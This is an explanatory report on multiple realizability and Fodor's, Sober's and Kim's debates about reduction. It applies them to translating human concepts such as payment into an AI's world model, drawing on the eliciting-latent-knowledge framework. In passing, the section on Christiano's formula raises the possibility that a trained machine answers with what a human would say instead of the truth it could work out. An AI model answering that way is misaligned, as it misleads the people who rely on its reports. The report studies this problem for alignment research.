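# Multiple realizability and true answers about human concepts that have no single machine counterpart

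## What does it mean for a human concept to have no single counterpart in a machine's model?

Multiple realization occurs when one concept covers things of several physical types because it applies to them for what they do rather than what they are made of. A spring trap and a sheet of glue are both mousetraps. Philosophers have argued over such concepts since the 1960s, mostly to settle whether psychology and economics reduce to physics. The same situation arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, when an AI that describes the world in finer terms than people do has to answer a question asked in human terms.

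Such an AI might take in camera footage and bank records and predict what will happen next. It predicts from a *world model*, an internal description of the world with its own variables and categories. Researchers call these variables and categories the AI's *ontology*, and it need not resemble a human one. For example, a machine that predicts plant growth very well might sort a garden into quite different categories from the trees and shrubs that people see. *Deconfusing ontology in AI alignment* uses the name "ontology mismatch" for the problem of translating human concepts and values into the ontology of a neural network. Extracting the ontology from the network in the first place is a separate problem, called ontology identification.

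### "Did Ana pay Ben?"

Suppose Ana owes Ben twenty euros, and somebody asks the machine, "Did Ana pay Ben?" The machine's world model contains moving coins, ink on cheques and changes in ledgers. It can forecast where a coin will land and when a bank's computer will overwrite a number. But it has no category of payment, so it has no single variable that is "yes" when Ana has paid and "no" when she hasn't.

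Payment is a *functional concept*, which means it applies to an event because of what the event does. Roughly, a payment moves money from one person to another to discharge a debt. The lower-level state that does this on a given occasion is the *realizer*. On Monday the realizer might be ten two-euro coins passing from Ana's hand to Ben's, and on Tuesday a signed cheque and the ledger entries that follow from it. The example goes back to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who observed in *Special Sciences* (1974) that some monetary exchanges involve strings of wampum (shell beads once used as money in North America), others dollar bills, and others the signing of a cheque. He used this variety to argue that economics can have its own categories without a match for each in physics.

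The realizer of a payment includes more than the movement of coins. If Ana hands Ben the same ten coins to hold while she ties her shoe, the coins move in the same way, but she hasn't paid him. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and Multiple Realizability* reports Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between a core realizer and a total realizer. The movement of the coins is only the core realizer of the payment. The total realizer also includes the loan on Friday, what Ana and Ben said, and the institutions that make the metal money. A machine that detected only coins changing hands would wrongly count the shoelace case as a payment.

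A *type* is a category of states or events, and a *token* is one particular state or event. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* illustrates this with the string "1 1 2", which contains three tokens of two types. Ana's payments on Monday and Tuesday are two tokens of one human type, while their realizers are tokens of two different machine types. *Token identity* is the claim that each particular higher-level event is some particular lower-level event, whether or not their types match. Monday's payment, for example, would be that particular passing of coins in those circumstances. This claim could hold for every payment even if no machine category corresponded to payment in general.

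Without a category of payment, the machine could describe payments only by a *disjunction*, such as "P1 or P2 or P3", in which each part is a disjunct. Some disjunctions are short. *Multiple Realizability* (Endicott, 2005) contrasts jade, which is either jadeite or nephrite, with being a planet, which can be realized by any mineral that could make up a large dense body in orbit. Payment has at least as wide a range of realizers as being a planet. Its disjunction is *open-ended*, meaning that nobody can list all the disjuncts in advance, because new realizers can always turn up. A list from 1974 would have left out the tap of a phone on a card reader, which is a payment in the same sense as the cheque. Fodor also insisted on this point, since a lawful match for monetary exchange would have to cover possible systems of exchange as well as existing ones.

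Hilary Putnam brought multiple realization into philosophy in a 1967 paper, with pain as his example. In *The nature of mental states*, a reprint of that paper, Putnam (1975) argued that someone who thinks pain is a brain state would have to find one physical-chemical state that mammals, reptiles and molluscs can all be in (octopuses are molluscs, and "certainly feel pain"), that no creature incapable of pain could be in, and that any extraterrestrial that feels pain would also be in. He allowed that evolution might conceivably produce the same physical correlate of pain everywhere, since the eyes of octopuses and mammals evolved from different kinds of cells and came out nearly identical. But the brain-state theory covers every psychological state, so one clear case of a state with different physical correlates in two species would refute it, and Putnam thought it overwhelmingly probable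 that hunger has different correlates in an octopus and a mammal. His own hypothesis was that pain is a functional state of the whole organism, defined by its relations to sensory inputs, behaviour and other internal states. A defender of brain states could still count "the mammal state or the octopus state" as one physical state. Putnam briefly dismissed this reply as ad hoc, and much of the later dispute is about whether he was justified in doing so.

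### Translate first, then answer

In 2021 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a simple formalization of the machine's side of the problem. Let S be the set of states in the human world model and S′ the set of states in the machine's. A state is a whole course of events, so one member of S might be "Ana borrows twenty euros on Friday and pays them back on Monday". Each model has a probability distribution over its states (P for the human, P′ for the machine) and a rule (O or O′) that gives the observations each state would produce. Both models share the same kind of observations, such as videos. A function called Answer takes a question and a probability distribution over human states and returns a reply. It represents what the question means to the person who asks it.

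Answer takes human states only, so the machine needs a way across. This is the *translation map* c, the function that sends each state in S′ to the state in S that it amounts to. For a question q and observations ω, the reply that Christiano wants is:

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω)))

Working from the inside of the formula outward, the machine first uses its own model to compute the probability of each machine state s′ given ω. It then uses c to convert this distribution into one over human states, and finally applies the meaning of the question.

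Suppose ω is a blurry video of Ana and Ben at a café table. The machine gives probability 0.5 to a history in which the coins go to Ben toward the loan, 0.3 to one in which Ana's phone triggers a change in two ledgers, and 0.2 to the shoelace history. The map sends the coin and ledger histories to human states in which Ana has paid, and the shoelace history to one in which she hasn't. The machine uses the concept of payment only in this translation. The probabilities for payment add up to 0.8, so the machine answers "probably yes".

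Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe a diamond in a vault. The human model has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault", "inside a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The machine's model has a variable for every point in space, which records what is at that point. A program can translate between them by searching the points for the diamond and setting the human variable to the value that matches its coordinates. Christiano, Cotra and Xu call a system that answers in this way a direct translator. Their example is about as easy as translation gets, because "diamond" can already be a value of the machine's variables and only the location has to be converted into broader categories. A payment would be harder to translate, because the machine could not look it up at any point in space.

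Christiano meant this as a simplification and said he doesn't think human cognition really works this way. He also assumed that the human model is rich enough for an intended map to make sense, and that translating first is the simplest way to answer arbitrary questions. In this set-up, a trained machine still might not use c, because training might instead produce a rule that predicts what a human observer would say.

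### Why the map is many-to-one

A finer model makes distinctions that a coarser one does not, so c must map many machine states to the same human state. In Christiano's example, the machine's model includes bacteria and the human's does not. The map discards the information about which bacteria live where, leaving a human model in which Alice gets sick seemingly by chance. *Dynamic and stochastic systems as a framework for metaphysics* (2015) explains how this apparent randomness can arise, since a system can be deterministic in its fine states but indeterministic once those states are grouped into coarse ones.

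*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026), which deals with maps from detailed states to coarse descriptions in physics and chemistry, notes that these maps discard information, and that the coarse description alone is compatible with the full range of detailed states. Similarly, nobody can tell from "Ana paid Ben" whether the payment was made in coins or by a ledger entry.

What c cannot do is send one machine state to two human states. If it did, the machine's complete description of the evening would leave open whether Ana had paid. Philosophers state this requirement as *supervenience*. One set of properties supervenes on another, as *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) defines it, if there can be no change in the first without a change in the second. In the 2015 framework a function σ expresses the same relation, taking each lower-level state to its higher-level state,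 and it divides the lower-level states into groups, one group for each higher-level state. The map c does this to the machine's states. So the human concept of Ana's having paid Ben corresponds to a whole set of them:

c⁻¹(Paid) = {s′ in S′ : c(s′) is a state in which Ana has paid Ben}

### One counterpart, none, or many

Here, a counterpart to a human concept is a category that the machine's model already uses for its own predictions and that covers exactly the states in that set. The existence of the set isn't enough, because the set exists for any human concept on which c is defined.

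Some human concepts have one counterpart. All water is H2O and all H2O is water, which is why the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses water as its contrast to multiply realized kinds. A *bridge law* can then link the two vocabularies, such as "x is water if and only if x is H2O". A concept can have one counterpart however many machine states are involved. Two bodies of gas at the same temperature differ in the position and direction of almost every molecule, yet in an ideal gas temperature corresponds to a single property, mean kinetic energy. Endicott credits this point to the philosopher Jaegwon Kim. A many-to-one map is therefore not enough for multiple realizability, although *The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* equates the two. Single counterparts may also be fairly common in practice, since according to *Natural Latents* current neural networks seem to contain a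 great deal of structure that people can interpret, including apparent representations of human concepts.

Other concepts have **no counterpart** because the machine's model leaves out the facts they depend on. Take a model that forecasts only the total spending in Ana's town. An evening when she paid Ben and an evening when she didn't may be the same state of that model. No function c could then distinguish them, and the honest answer would be that the model can't determine whether she paid him. A model that contains the facts but lacks the category has a much milder defect. Christiano and colleagues consider a worst case in which the best predictive model has dropped familiar variables such as "diamond" and "robber", and they still believe there should be some correct way to read answers off it.

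From here on, this report considers concepts with **many counterparts**. The map c is defined and the machine's states determine whether Ana paid, but c⁻¹(Paid) is spread over several machine categories, none of which covers all of it. Endicott's definition of multiple realization makes this precise. Applied to payment, it requires that coins, in the right circumstances, suffice for payment without any change in a ledger, and that a change in ledgers, in the right circumstances, suffices without any coins. It also requires that there be no further lower-level property K such that, as a matter of law, a payment occurs if and only if K does. This last condition excludes temperature in an ideal gas, because mean kinetic energy is such a K.

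It can be hard to tell from outside whether a hidden K exists. In a well-known experiment described by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, researchers redirected the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the animals could apparently still see. This looked like vision with a new realizer, but sceptics replied that the ferrets saw much worse than normal ones and that their auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex. Payment is a clearer example of a concept with several realizers, since hardly anyone expects coins, cheques and phone taps to turn out physically alike. The answer can also depend on the range of situations considered. Temperature has a single match in a gas, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it amounts to something different in a solid and something different again in a plasma. A human concept could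 likewise have a single counterpart in a machine's model across all the situations in its training and several counterparts outside them.

One objection is that the machine could coin a word for the entire disjunction and so have a single category after all. Whether that is enough depends on what else we require of a category. A *kind* is a category that figures in laws or supports reliable generalization, as copper does. Fodor's example of a category that is not a kind is whatever has been transported to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower. Copper is also *projectible*, meaning that finding that some samples conduct electricity is evidence that further samples will. Finding that some of the things near the Eiffel Tower conduct electricity is no evidence about the rest. The category "coins in these circumstances, or ledgers in those, or …" might turn out to resemble either. *Physics, Determinism,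 and the Brain* (2020) goes further, arguing that one can define such a set of lower-level states only by using the higher-level concept, partly because there are billions of ways to realize it. The gas example shows that billions of ways are not enough by themselves to establish this, but if the conclusion is right for payment, the machine could not define its new word without using the human concept.

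Asking whether the machine can answer "Did Ana pay Ben?" therefore combines three questions, about truth, computation and training. The first is whether "yes, she paid him" can be true when nothing in the machine's model corresponds to "paid" as a single category. The second is whether the machine can work the answer out from coins, ink and ledgers, including for ways of paying that nobody has listed. The third is whether the limited number of payments developers can label is enough to teach the machine the rule they had in mind. The machine might be unable to work out a true answer, or it might be able to but have learned to give a different one.

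## Why did Fodor hold that a higher-level kind needs no single lower-level match?

Fodor wrote *Special Sciences* against a view then common among philosophers of science, that every true theory in the special sciences (psychology, economics and everything else above physics) should in the long run reduce to physics. He thought its supporters had confused two claims. He accepted the first, that physics is general, so any event that falls under the laws of some science is a physical event and also falls under the laws of physics. The second is that every category of the special sciences has a matching category in physics, which he thought was probably false. If the first claim can be true without the second, a machine's finer model could describe every one of Ana's payments without containing a category of payment.

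### The classical scheme

Reduction, in the sense that Fodor attacked, has a precise form. It involves three sorts of law:

- The special science has a law S1 → S2, which means that situations of type S1 bring about situations of type S2.
- Two bridge laws, S1 ↔ P1 and S2 ↔ P2, link these types to physical ones.
- Physics has a law P1 → P2.

Anything in an S1 situation is then in a P1 situation, which leads to a P2 situation by the laws of physics, and every P2 situation is an S2 situation. So the law of the special science follows from physics and the bridge laws. A science reduces to physics if all its laws do. The reduction can also go through intermediate sciences, for example from psychology to neurology to biochemistry to physics. Tahko (2021), in *Unity of Science*, traces this use of bridge laws to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, who held in 1961 that one theory reduces to another if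 the first follows logically from the second together with such links.

Fodor read the double arrow in a bridge law as an identity between events, so that each event of something's being S1 is the same event as its being P1. He chose this reading because a dualist could accept every bridge law if the arrow meant only that S1 and P1 always occur together as a matter of law. The dualist could still believe that pain is a non-physical event that accompanies a physical one.

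### Token physicalism, type physicalism and reductionism

With this reading in place, he could separate three positions that are easy to mix up.

| Position | What it claims | Applied to payment | Which of the others it implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token physicalism | Every event that the sciences talk about is a physical event | Each particular payment is some physical event | Neither |
| Type physicalism | Every property in the laws of any science is a physical property | Being a payment is itself a physical property | Token physicalism |
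| Reductionism | Token physicalism is true, and every kind in a special science has a matching kind in physics | Some physical kind covers all payments and nothing else, as a matter of law | Token physicalism |

Token physicalism is the claim of token identity with physics as the lower level. It doesn't imply type physicalism, because one event can have two different properties. Ana's signing a cheque may be the same event as her paying Ben, but signing isn't the same property as paying, since people also sign birthday cards. Type physicalism does imply token physicalism if an event is just something's having a property at a time. If being a payment were a physical property, then every payment would be a physical event.

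Reductionism and type physicalism are close, but neither implies the other. Two distinct properties could, as a matter of law, apply to exactly the same events, which would give reductionism without type physicalism. Type physicalism could also hold without reductionism, because a physical property need not be a physical kind. For example, having travelled to within three miles of the Eiffel Tower is plausibly a physical property, but it appears in no law of physics.

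Fodor thought that evidence could support token physicalism without a match between types. He imagined a world in which every psychological event goes with some neural event, but psychological events of one type go with neural events of many types. He thought this pattern could support token physicalism just as well as a match between types, so long as the neural events shared whatever makes a psychological event the type it is. If that were its effect on behaviour, the neural events would need to have the same effect but could differ in every other way. Neurology might even explain why they all have that effect. Similarly, the passing of the coins and the change in the ledgers need only share the features that make each of them a payment, such as discharging Ana's debt. The translation map c has to track those features but does not have to track the others.

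### Gresham's law and the econophysicist

The logic so far leaves open whether the kinds of the special sciences have physical matches. Fodor counted a category as a natural kind relative to a science if it appears in that science's laws. He admitted that this is circular, since people who disagree about the laws will also disagree about the kinds. But he thought it obvious that the special sciences contain useful generalizations about events whose physical descriptions have nothing in common, and that this lack of overlap often doesn't affect whether the generalizations are true.

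Fodor's example was Gresham's law, the tendency of bad money to drive out good. Suppose that two coins have the same face value, but one contains gold worth about that much and the other contains cheaper metal. People will spend the cheap coin and keep the gold one, until mostly cheap coins circulate. Tahko recounts that Paul Oppenheim and Hilary Putnam had used the law for the opposite purpose in 1958, as a case of successful reduction, because the preferences of individual people can explain it. He points out that this explanation only reduces economics to psychology, and that it is much less clear how to explain the preferences in terms of neurons.

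Fodor argued that a physical description covering every monetary exchange would be "wildly disjunctive", because it would have to include beads, banknotes and cheques. He allowed that, if physics is general, an immortal "econophysicist" could look back at the end of history and find a physical predicate true of all the monetary exchanges there had ever been and of nothing else. But only brute enumeration could convince anyone that the predicate fitted (a thought he adapted from Donald Davidson), and it would hardly pick out a physical kind. The match wouldn't be a law either, because a law would also have to cover currencies that nobody ever invents.

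Fodor offered these as reasons for doubt, not as a proof. Whether the kinds match is an empirical question, and there could turn out to be a physical kind that matches monetary exchange, though this would be "an accident on a cosmic scale". He expected no match in psychology either, partly because of early artificial intelligence. If automata could satisfy psychological predicates, no neurological kind could cover everything with a psychology, since automata have no neurons. He remarked that nobody had meant the unity of science to depend on the work of Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote some of the first AI programs.

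### A weaker scheme, with a law for each disjunct

Fodor didn't want to give up the unity of science altogether. He proposed a looser version, in which a bridge statement can have a disjunction on its physical side:

S1 ↔ P1 or P2 or … or Pn

S2 ↔ P\*1 or P\*2 or … or P\*m

The starred letters are the physical realizers of S2. If the higher-level law has no exceptions, each realizer of S1 must lead, by some physical law, to a realizer of S2. In Gresham's law, S1 would be a situation in which good and bad money must pass at the same value, and S2 one in which the good money has gone out of circulation. P1 might involve heavy and light silver coins, and lead to the heavy coins lying in chests. P2 might involve polished and unpolished shell beads, and lead to the polished beads leaving on ships. The physical explanations of these two sequences needn't resemble each other.

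Fodor saw a difficulty here. If P1 brings about P\*1 and P2 brings about P\*2, then whenever P1 or P2 occurs, P\*1 or P\*2 occurs. Extending this to the whole list gives one long physical generalization from the realizers of S1 to the realizers of S2. If that generalization were a law, then by Fodor's own definition the two disjunctions would be physical kinds, and reductionism would be true after all.

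Fodor replied that joining laws with "or" gives a true statement but not always a law. It is a law that sunlight on green plants causes them to make carbohydrates, and another that friction causes heat. He did not think it a law that either sunlight on green plants or friction causes either carbohydrate synthesis or heat. He conceded that someone could count such statements as laws, but that person could no longer say that kinds are the categories that figure in laws, and Fodor didn't know what else a kind might be.

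The weaker scheme also allows higher-level laws to have exceptions. Generalizations in psychology and economics nearly always have some, while Fodor assumed that the basic laws of physics have none. The classical scheme can't accommodate both. If S1 always comes with P1, P1 always leads to P2 and P2 always comes with S2, then S1 always leads to S2. An exception would require a bridge law to fail, and then some S1 events would not be P1 events, which defeats the purpose of having bridge laws. In the weaker scheme, an exception occurs when no physical law connects a particular realizer of S1 to any realizer of S2. Suppose the better of two moneys is salt, in a place so damp that stored salt dissolves. People there have good reason to spend their salt quickly, so the good money stays in circulation and Gresham's law fails without any physical law being broken.

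We could get rid of the exceptions by splitting the higher-level categories wherever the physics differs. Economics would then have separate categories for silver money, bead money and salt money, but as Fodor said, economists would have nothing left to say about money. He argued more generally that we would need special sciences even if the lower-level details were easy to observe. If brains were on the outside, where everybody could look at them, neurology would still lack the categories that psychology needs. By the same reasoning, sharper cameras and a more detailed world model would not by themselves give a machine the category of payment.

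### Does an "or" stop physics from explaining a law?

Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, agreed that higher-level properties have many realizers but denied that this prevents physics from explaining higher-level laws. He wrote out the derivation that the weaker scheme makes available. In Fodor's letters, and with the realizers paired off for simplicity, it is:

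1. If Pi then P\*i, for each i from 1 to n.
2. So if P1 or P2 or … or Pn, then P\*1 or P\*2 or … or P\*n.
3. S1 if and only if P1 or P2 or … or Pn.
4. S2 if and only if P\*1 or P\*2 or … or P\*n.
5. So if S1 then S2.

The premises are true by assumption and the conclusion follows from them. To deny that they explain the higher-level law, Fodor has to say that only laws can explain a law, and that the lines containing "or" aren't laws. Sober found it hard to believe that the word "or" could make a law inexplicable. The law that water at a certain pressure boils above 100°C amounts to saying that water boils at 101°C, at 102°C and so on, and nobody objects to it. If the phrase "above 100°C" is enough to make this an acceptable law, then one could equally introduce a single letter for "P1 or P2 or … or Pn".

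Sober accepted that water boils by the same type of process at every temperature above 100°C, whereas coins and beads leave circulation through quite different physical processes, but he didn't see why this difference would show that laws can't be disjunctive. He also called Fodor's warning about losing the definition of a kind "prudential, not evidential". Like Pascal's wager, the warning gives a reason to want something to be true but no evidence that it is.

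Sober seems right about explanation. Somebody who knew how each realizer of S1 leads to a realizer of S2, and knew that the list was complete, would understand why the higher-level law holds. But Fodor could accept most of this. He said that the main point of reduction is to set out the physical mechanisms by which events conform to the laws of the special sciences, and the derivation does that one realizer at a time. He needed to deny that the whole disjunction is a physical kind. Sober gave no argument that it is one, and he admitted that he had no other account of kinds.

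Fodor could also question whether the list is ever complete, as line 3 requires, since the disjunction is open-ended. Sober anticipated this, and said that appealing to open-ended lists is a different argument from appealing to multiple realization. If the trouble is only that we don't yet know all the realizers, it has no bearing on what physics could explain in principle. That is fair, but the econophysicist knew every exchange that had ever happened and still lacked a law, because his predicate didn't have to cover the exchanges that could have happened. Sober could extend the list to all physically possible realizers, though it would then perhaps be infinitely long.

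Both philosophers in this dispute assume that a realizer is enough for the thing it realizes. If the ledger change, in its circumstances, is enough for payment, then the machine's answer "yes, she paid him" is true whether or not the disjunction of all such realizers is a law. The answer "no" is true only if no possible realizer occurred, including any that nobody has listed.

Sober also showed why a very good predictor might get by without higher-level categories. Let L be all the lower-level facts at one time, H all the higher-level facts at that time, and B some later event. Splitting the cases according to whether H holds gives:

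Pr(B | L) = Pr(B | L and H) × Pr(H | L) + Pr(B and not-H | L)

If the lower-level facts settle the higher-level ones, Pr(H | L) is 1 and the last term is 0, so Pr(B | L) equals Pr(B | L and H). A machine that had every physical detail would therefore predict no better if it were also given the fact that Ana had paid. But adding lower-level facts to higher-level ones can improve a prediction. Sober imagined that cigarette smoke always contains one of two carcinogens, one more dangerous than the other. The risk from smoking is then an average of the two risks, weighted by how often smokers inhale each substance. If the risks were 30% and 10% and each substance turned up half the time, the average risk would be 20%, but each smoker's actual risk would be either 30% or 10%. Real machines don't have every physical detail, so a category like payment might still help them predict.

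Some later defenders of multiple realization have argued that a higher-level term describes what its realizers have in common, while a disjunction of those realizers doesn't. For example, "they are all pineapples or prime numbers" doesn't tell us what pineapples and prime numbers have in common. Sober considered this a change of subject, because Putnam and Fodor had been arguing about what physics can explain. But a machine that has to answer questions in human terms only needs to describe things in those terms.

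### Is metal the only realizer of Gresham's law?

More recently, Todorović and Bregant (2025) criticized Fodor's example in *Sacrificing Natural Kinds*, arguing that Gresham's law would almost certainly fail for any money except metal. They describe how the Duchess of Brabant set up a mint in the early 1390s near her rival, the Count of Flanders, to make coins that looked like his but contained slightly less metal. Most people couldn't tell the coins apart, but experts could, and they profited by melting the Count's coins and striking lighter ones from the metal. This works because people can melt and recast silver, but not shells or paper. Since one physical description covers all metals (they have free electrons in the outer shells of their atoms), Todorović and Bregant conclude that Gresham's law has a single realizer.

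The history of money doesn't support this. Selgin (2003), in *Gresham's Law*, explains that people may also hoard good coins or send them abroad without melting them. On his account, Gresham's law works because people are legally compelled to accept good and bad money at the same official value. Without that compulsion, good money has often displaced bad money. When private mints in California made gold coins after the gold rush, the better coins captured the market because nobody had to take the worse ones. The bad money can also be paper. In 1775 the Continental Congress declared that anyone who refused its paper bills at face value was an enemy of the country, and open trading in coin stopped. Selgin regards this as a perfectly valid extension of Gresham's law.

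One case involves wampum, Fodor's own example. According to AIER, an American economic research institute, the director of the Dutch colony of New Netherland fixed the rate at four white beads to the stiver, a small Dutch coin. A translation in the New Amsterdam History Center's *Dutch colonial council minutes, 11 April* gives the colonial council's complaint of 18 April 1641 that people were paying only with dirty, unpolished beads from other regions, where these were worth half as much, while the good polished beads went abroad and disappeared. The good beads left circulation without being melted down. The council then stopped treating the two as equal, keeping polished beads at four to the stiver and setting unpolished ones at five and then six.

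Wampum wasn't a single material either. The University of Notre Dame's *Money Substitutes in New Netherland and Early New York* quotes another ordinance, from 1650, that lists imitation beads of stone, bone, glass, horn and even wood among those in circulation.

Even if Gresham's law held only for metal money, metal would not be the physical match that reductionism needs. Silver ore has free electrons too, and it isn't money. Free electrons explain why silver conducts electricity, but not why people hide their heavier coins. A physical match for the law would also have to cover the courts, fines and official proclamations involved in legal compulsion, which are as physically varied as money.

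Another objection is that Gresham's law may not be a law. Rolnick and Weber (1983), in *Gresham's Law or Gresham's Fallacy*, argued that it has too many overlooked exceptions to count as one. Selgin replied that their cases show only that it fails where nobody enforces equal values. Fodor only supposed that the law is true, and he added that any true generalization from a future economics would do just as well. His argument still needs at least one such generalization to hold across physically different kinds of money. The wampum case makes it more plausible that Gresham's law does.

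### Are the categories of economics natural kinds?

Todorović and Bregant also object to the claim that physical descriptions are irrelevant to the truth of higher-level generalizations. If that were so, they say, cognitive science could hardly have gained so much from combining psychology with neuroscience. But Fodor claimed only that it is often irrelevant whether the physical descriptions *have anything in common*. Each could still matter a great deal in its own case. They also say he never explains why the laws of special sciences have exceptions, but the weaker scheme contains an explanation. Their own explanation, that such laws hold only under background conditions that other sciences can identify, is largely compatible with his.

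Todorović and Bregant's objection to natural kinds is more serious. Fodor inferred that monetary exchange is a natural kind from the fact that economics uses the category. Tahko had already called this a serious flaw, since a science can use a predicate that corresponds to no genuine kind. Todorović and Bregant point out that scientists use ideal gases and frictionless planes in their laws, though neither exists. They propose to speak of "scientific kinds", which may be real but are somewhat arbitrary, because they pick out an aspect of the world that suits the purposes of a particular science. They borrow an extreme example of an arbitrary category from the philosopher Michael Devitt, "grugru", which applies to anything that is an acid, a river or a bachelor. All these things exist, but nobody would call grugru a natural kind.

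Fodor could give up the word "natural" without much loss, because his definition only required that a category figure in the laws of some science, and he concluded that the categories of one science need not match those of another. Todorović and Bregant accept that the special sciences have this sort of relative autonomy, and Tahko holds that even a reductionist about what exists can let economics keep its own categories. It is harder for Fodor to concede that these categories are arbitrary. Grugru is arbitrary because knowing that some acids are corrosive gives no reason to expect anything of rivers or bachelors. Money can't be arbitrary in that way, because someone who had watched light silver coins drive out heavy ones could have predicted what would happen to polished beads in New Netherland. Jaegwon Kim doubted that a category with such varied realizers could support predictions like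 this, and Fodor answered him in 1997.

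## If the match is a disjunction, is the human concept still a kind?

Fodor and Putnam treated the variety of pain's realizers as a reason to regard psychology as an independent science. Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, accepted the variety but argued that if pain really has such different realizers, it isn't a scientific kind, and no single science can cover every creature that feels it. The same reasoning would count against treating payment as a scientific kind, because someone who had watched heavy silver coins go out of circulation would have had no good reason to draw conclusions about polished beads used as money.

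Fodor's definition of a kind was circular, as he admitted, so it gave no independent reason to deny that a disjunction of very different realizers is a kind. Kim tried to supply such a reason by appealing to projectibility. He argued that when the disjuncts are unlike enough, finding a feature in some members of the disjunction is no evidence that the others have it.

### Kim's argument in steps

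For simplicity, Kim supposed that pain has three realizers: a neural state Nh in humans, Nr in reptiles and Nm in Martians. He gave two arguments for his conclusion, one from evidence (steps 1 to 4) and one from causes (steps 5 to 7).

1. As a matter of law, a creature is in pain if and only if it is in Nh or Nr or Nm. Call this disjunction N.
2. A scientific kind must be projectible.
3. N is not projectible, because its disjuncts are too unlike one another.
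4. Pain and N go together as a matter of law, so either both are projectible or neither is.
5. Science sorts things into kinds by their causal powers, meaning what they can bring about.
6. Each instance of pain has exactly the causal powers of its realizer on that occasion.
7. Nh, Nr and Nm have different causal powers, so pains with different realizers belong to different kinds.
8. Pain is therefore not a scientific kind. There can be theories of human pain, reptile pain and Martian pain, but no unified theory of pain.

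Step 1 requires only that pain match the disjunction N wherever the actual laws of nature hold. Kim allowed the list to be infinite or open-ended, as long as N covers every state that could realize pain under those laws. Block (1996), in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, called it a red herring to object that pain can't match such a disjunction "as a matter of law" because laws don't contain messy disjunctions. If it is a law that metals expand when heated, then every metal either expands when heated or consists of green cheese. Few people would call that second statement a law, but it holds wherever the actual laws of nature hold, which is all step 1 requires.

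### From jadeite to nephrite

Kim supports step 3 with an analogy to jade, a name for two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found every one of them green. "Jade is green" then looks like a well-confirmed law. But if someone checked the records and discovered that all the pieces were jadeite, Kim thought we should stop regarding "Jade is green" as well confirmed, because it combines a claim about jadeite, for which the evidence is excellent, with a claim about nephrite, for which there is none.

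We could still show that all jade is green by examining every piece in the world, just as we could show that all the coins in a pocket are copper by emptying the pocket. But a law is supposed to let us reason from the pieces we have examined to the next one.

In Block's medical version, 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis have taken ibuprofen and it has helped them all. Each of them also has "arthritis or lupus", so their records appear to confirm that ibuprofen helps people who have arthritis or lupus. That generalization implies that ibuprofen helps people with lupus, although the records contain no information about lupus. If every disjunction were projectible, we could get evidence about any disease by studying a different one.

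Suppose there is at first a 50% chance that ibuprofen helps with arthritis and an independent 50% chance that it helps with lupus, so the chance that it helps with both is 25%. After the 50,000 successes, the chance for arthritis is close to 100%, and the chance for both is about 50%. The records therefore support the combined claim, since its probability has roughly doubled, but the chance for lupus is still 50%. Evidence for a projectible generalization has to support all of it, and this evidence supports only the part about arthritis.

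Kim anticipated the objection that we can split any kind in this way. An emerald is either an African emerald or a non-African emerald, so "All emeralds are green" also combines two claims. He answered that this disjunction is harmless because African emeralds resemble other emeralds in the ways that matter. A disjunction is a problem only if its disjuncts are heterogeneous. In a footnote he suggested that two kinds are heterogeneous, in one useful sense, if and only if their disjunction is not a kind. That makes it true by definition that a heterogeneous disjunction is not a kind, so the question is whether Nh, Nr and Nm are heterogeneous in this sense. Physical difference alone can't settle that, because any two emeralds also differ physically in many ways.

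Block suspected that green jadeite is some evidence about nephrite. The two minerals look alike, which is part of why people call them both jade, and there must be limits on how nature can make a stone with that appearance. Those limits could well produce other similarities. In terms of the earlier numbers, the two chances wouldn't be independent. If nephrite had a 50% chance of being green at the outset, but a 60% chance given that jadeite is green, then a million green pieces of jadeite would raise the chance only to 60%. The effect is slight, but it makes projectibility a matter of degree. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed* (1993), was willing to concede jade altogether, but he complained that it was Kim's only real example apart from the mind, and that Kim had hardly looked at sciences such as genetics, whose multiply realized categories work reasonably well.

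### Could pain be a kind if its disjunction is not?

Given step 4, Fodor cannot hold, as he wanted to, that pain is a kind and N is not. If both are projectible, a physical disjunction is a kind and can serve in a bridge law. If neither is projectible, there is no general science of pain.

Kim thought functionalists in particular couldn't have this combination. Many of them say pain is a *second-order property*, the property of having some other property that plays a certain role. A property might play the role if tissue damage causes it and it causes distress and avoidance. Suppose Nh, Nr and Nm are the only properties that play this role. Then having some property that plays it is having Nh or Nr or Nm. Kim concluded that the second-order property is the disjunction under a shorter description. Block compares this with being a sleeping drug, which is the property of having some chemical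 property that causes sleep. Suppose secobarbital and diazepam are the only possible sleeping drugs, and a laboratory finds that every sample it tests causes cancer. If all the samples are secobarbital, the results don't justify much confidence that diazepam causes cancer too.

In *Special Sciences: Still Autonomous After All These Years* (1997), Fodor tried to distinguish pain from jade. As Block reports the argument, jade is a *closed* disjunction because nothing except jadeite and nephrite could have been jade. Even glass treated to look and behave like jade would not be jade. Pain is an *open* disjunction because there could be pains in silicon, even if there aren't any. Block replied that this makes matters worse for Fodor, because if jadeite is a poor guide to nephrite, the known realizers of pain should be an even poorer guide to an unlimited range of possible ones.

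Fodor's distinction gives a reason to doubt that pain and N are the same property. Under different laws of nature, other states might play the role of pain, so a creature could be in pain without being in any state on Kim's list. But step 4 requires only that pain and N coincide under the actual laws. Fodor's point about silicon doesn't count against this, because N already includes any silicon states that could realize pain under those laws.

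Block found a different gap in step 4. Someone who doesn't know that pain and N go together could be justified in expecting the next injured animal to be in pain, without being justified in expecting it to be in N. If projectibility concerned what people are justified in believing, pain could be projectible even if N was not. Kim therefore needs an objective notion of projectibility, on which evidence supports a conclusion whether or not anybody knows that it does. Block assumed that such a notion is available.

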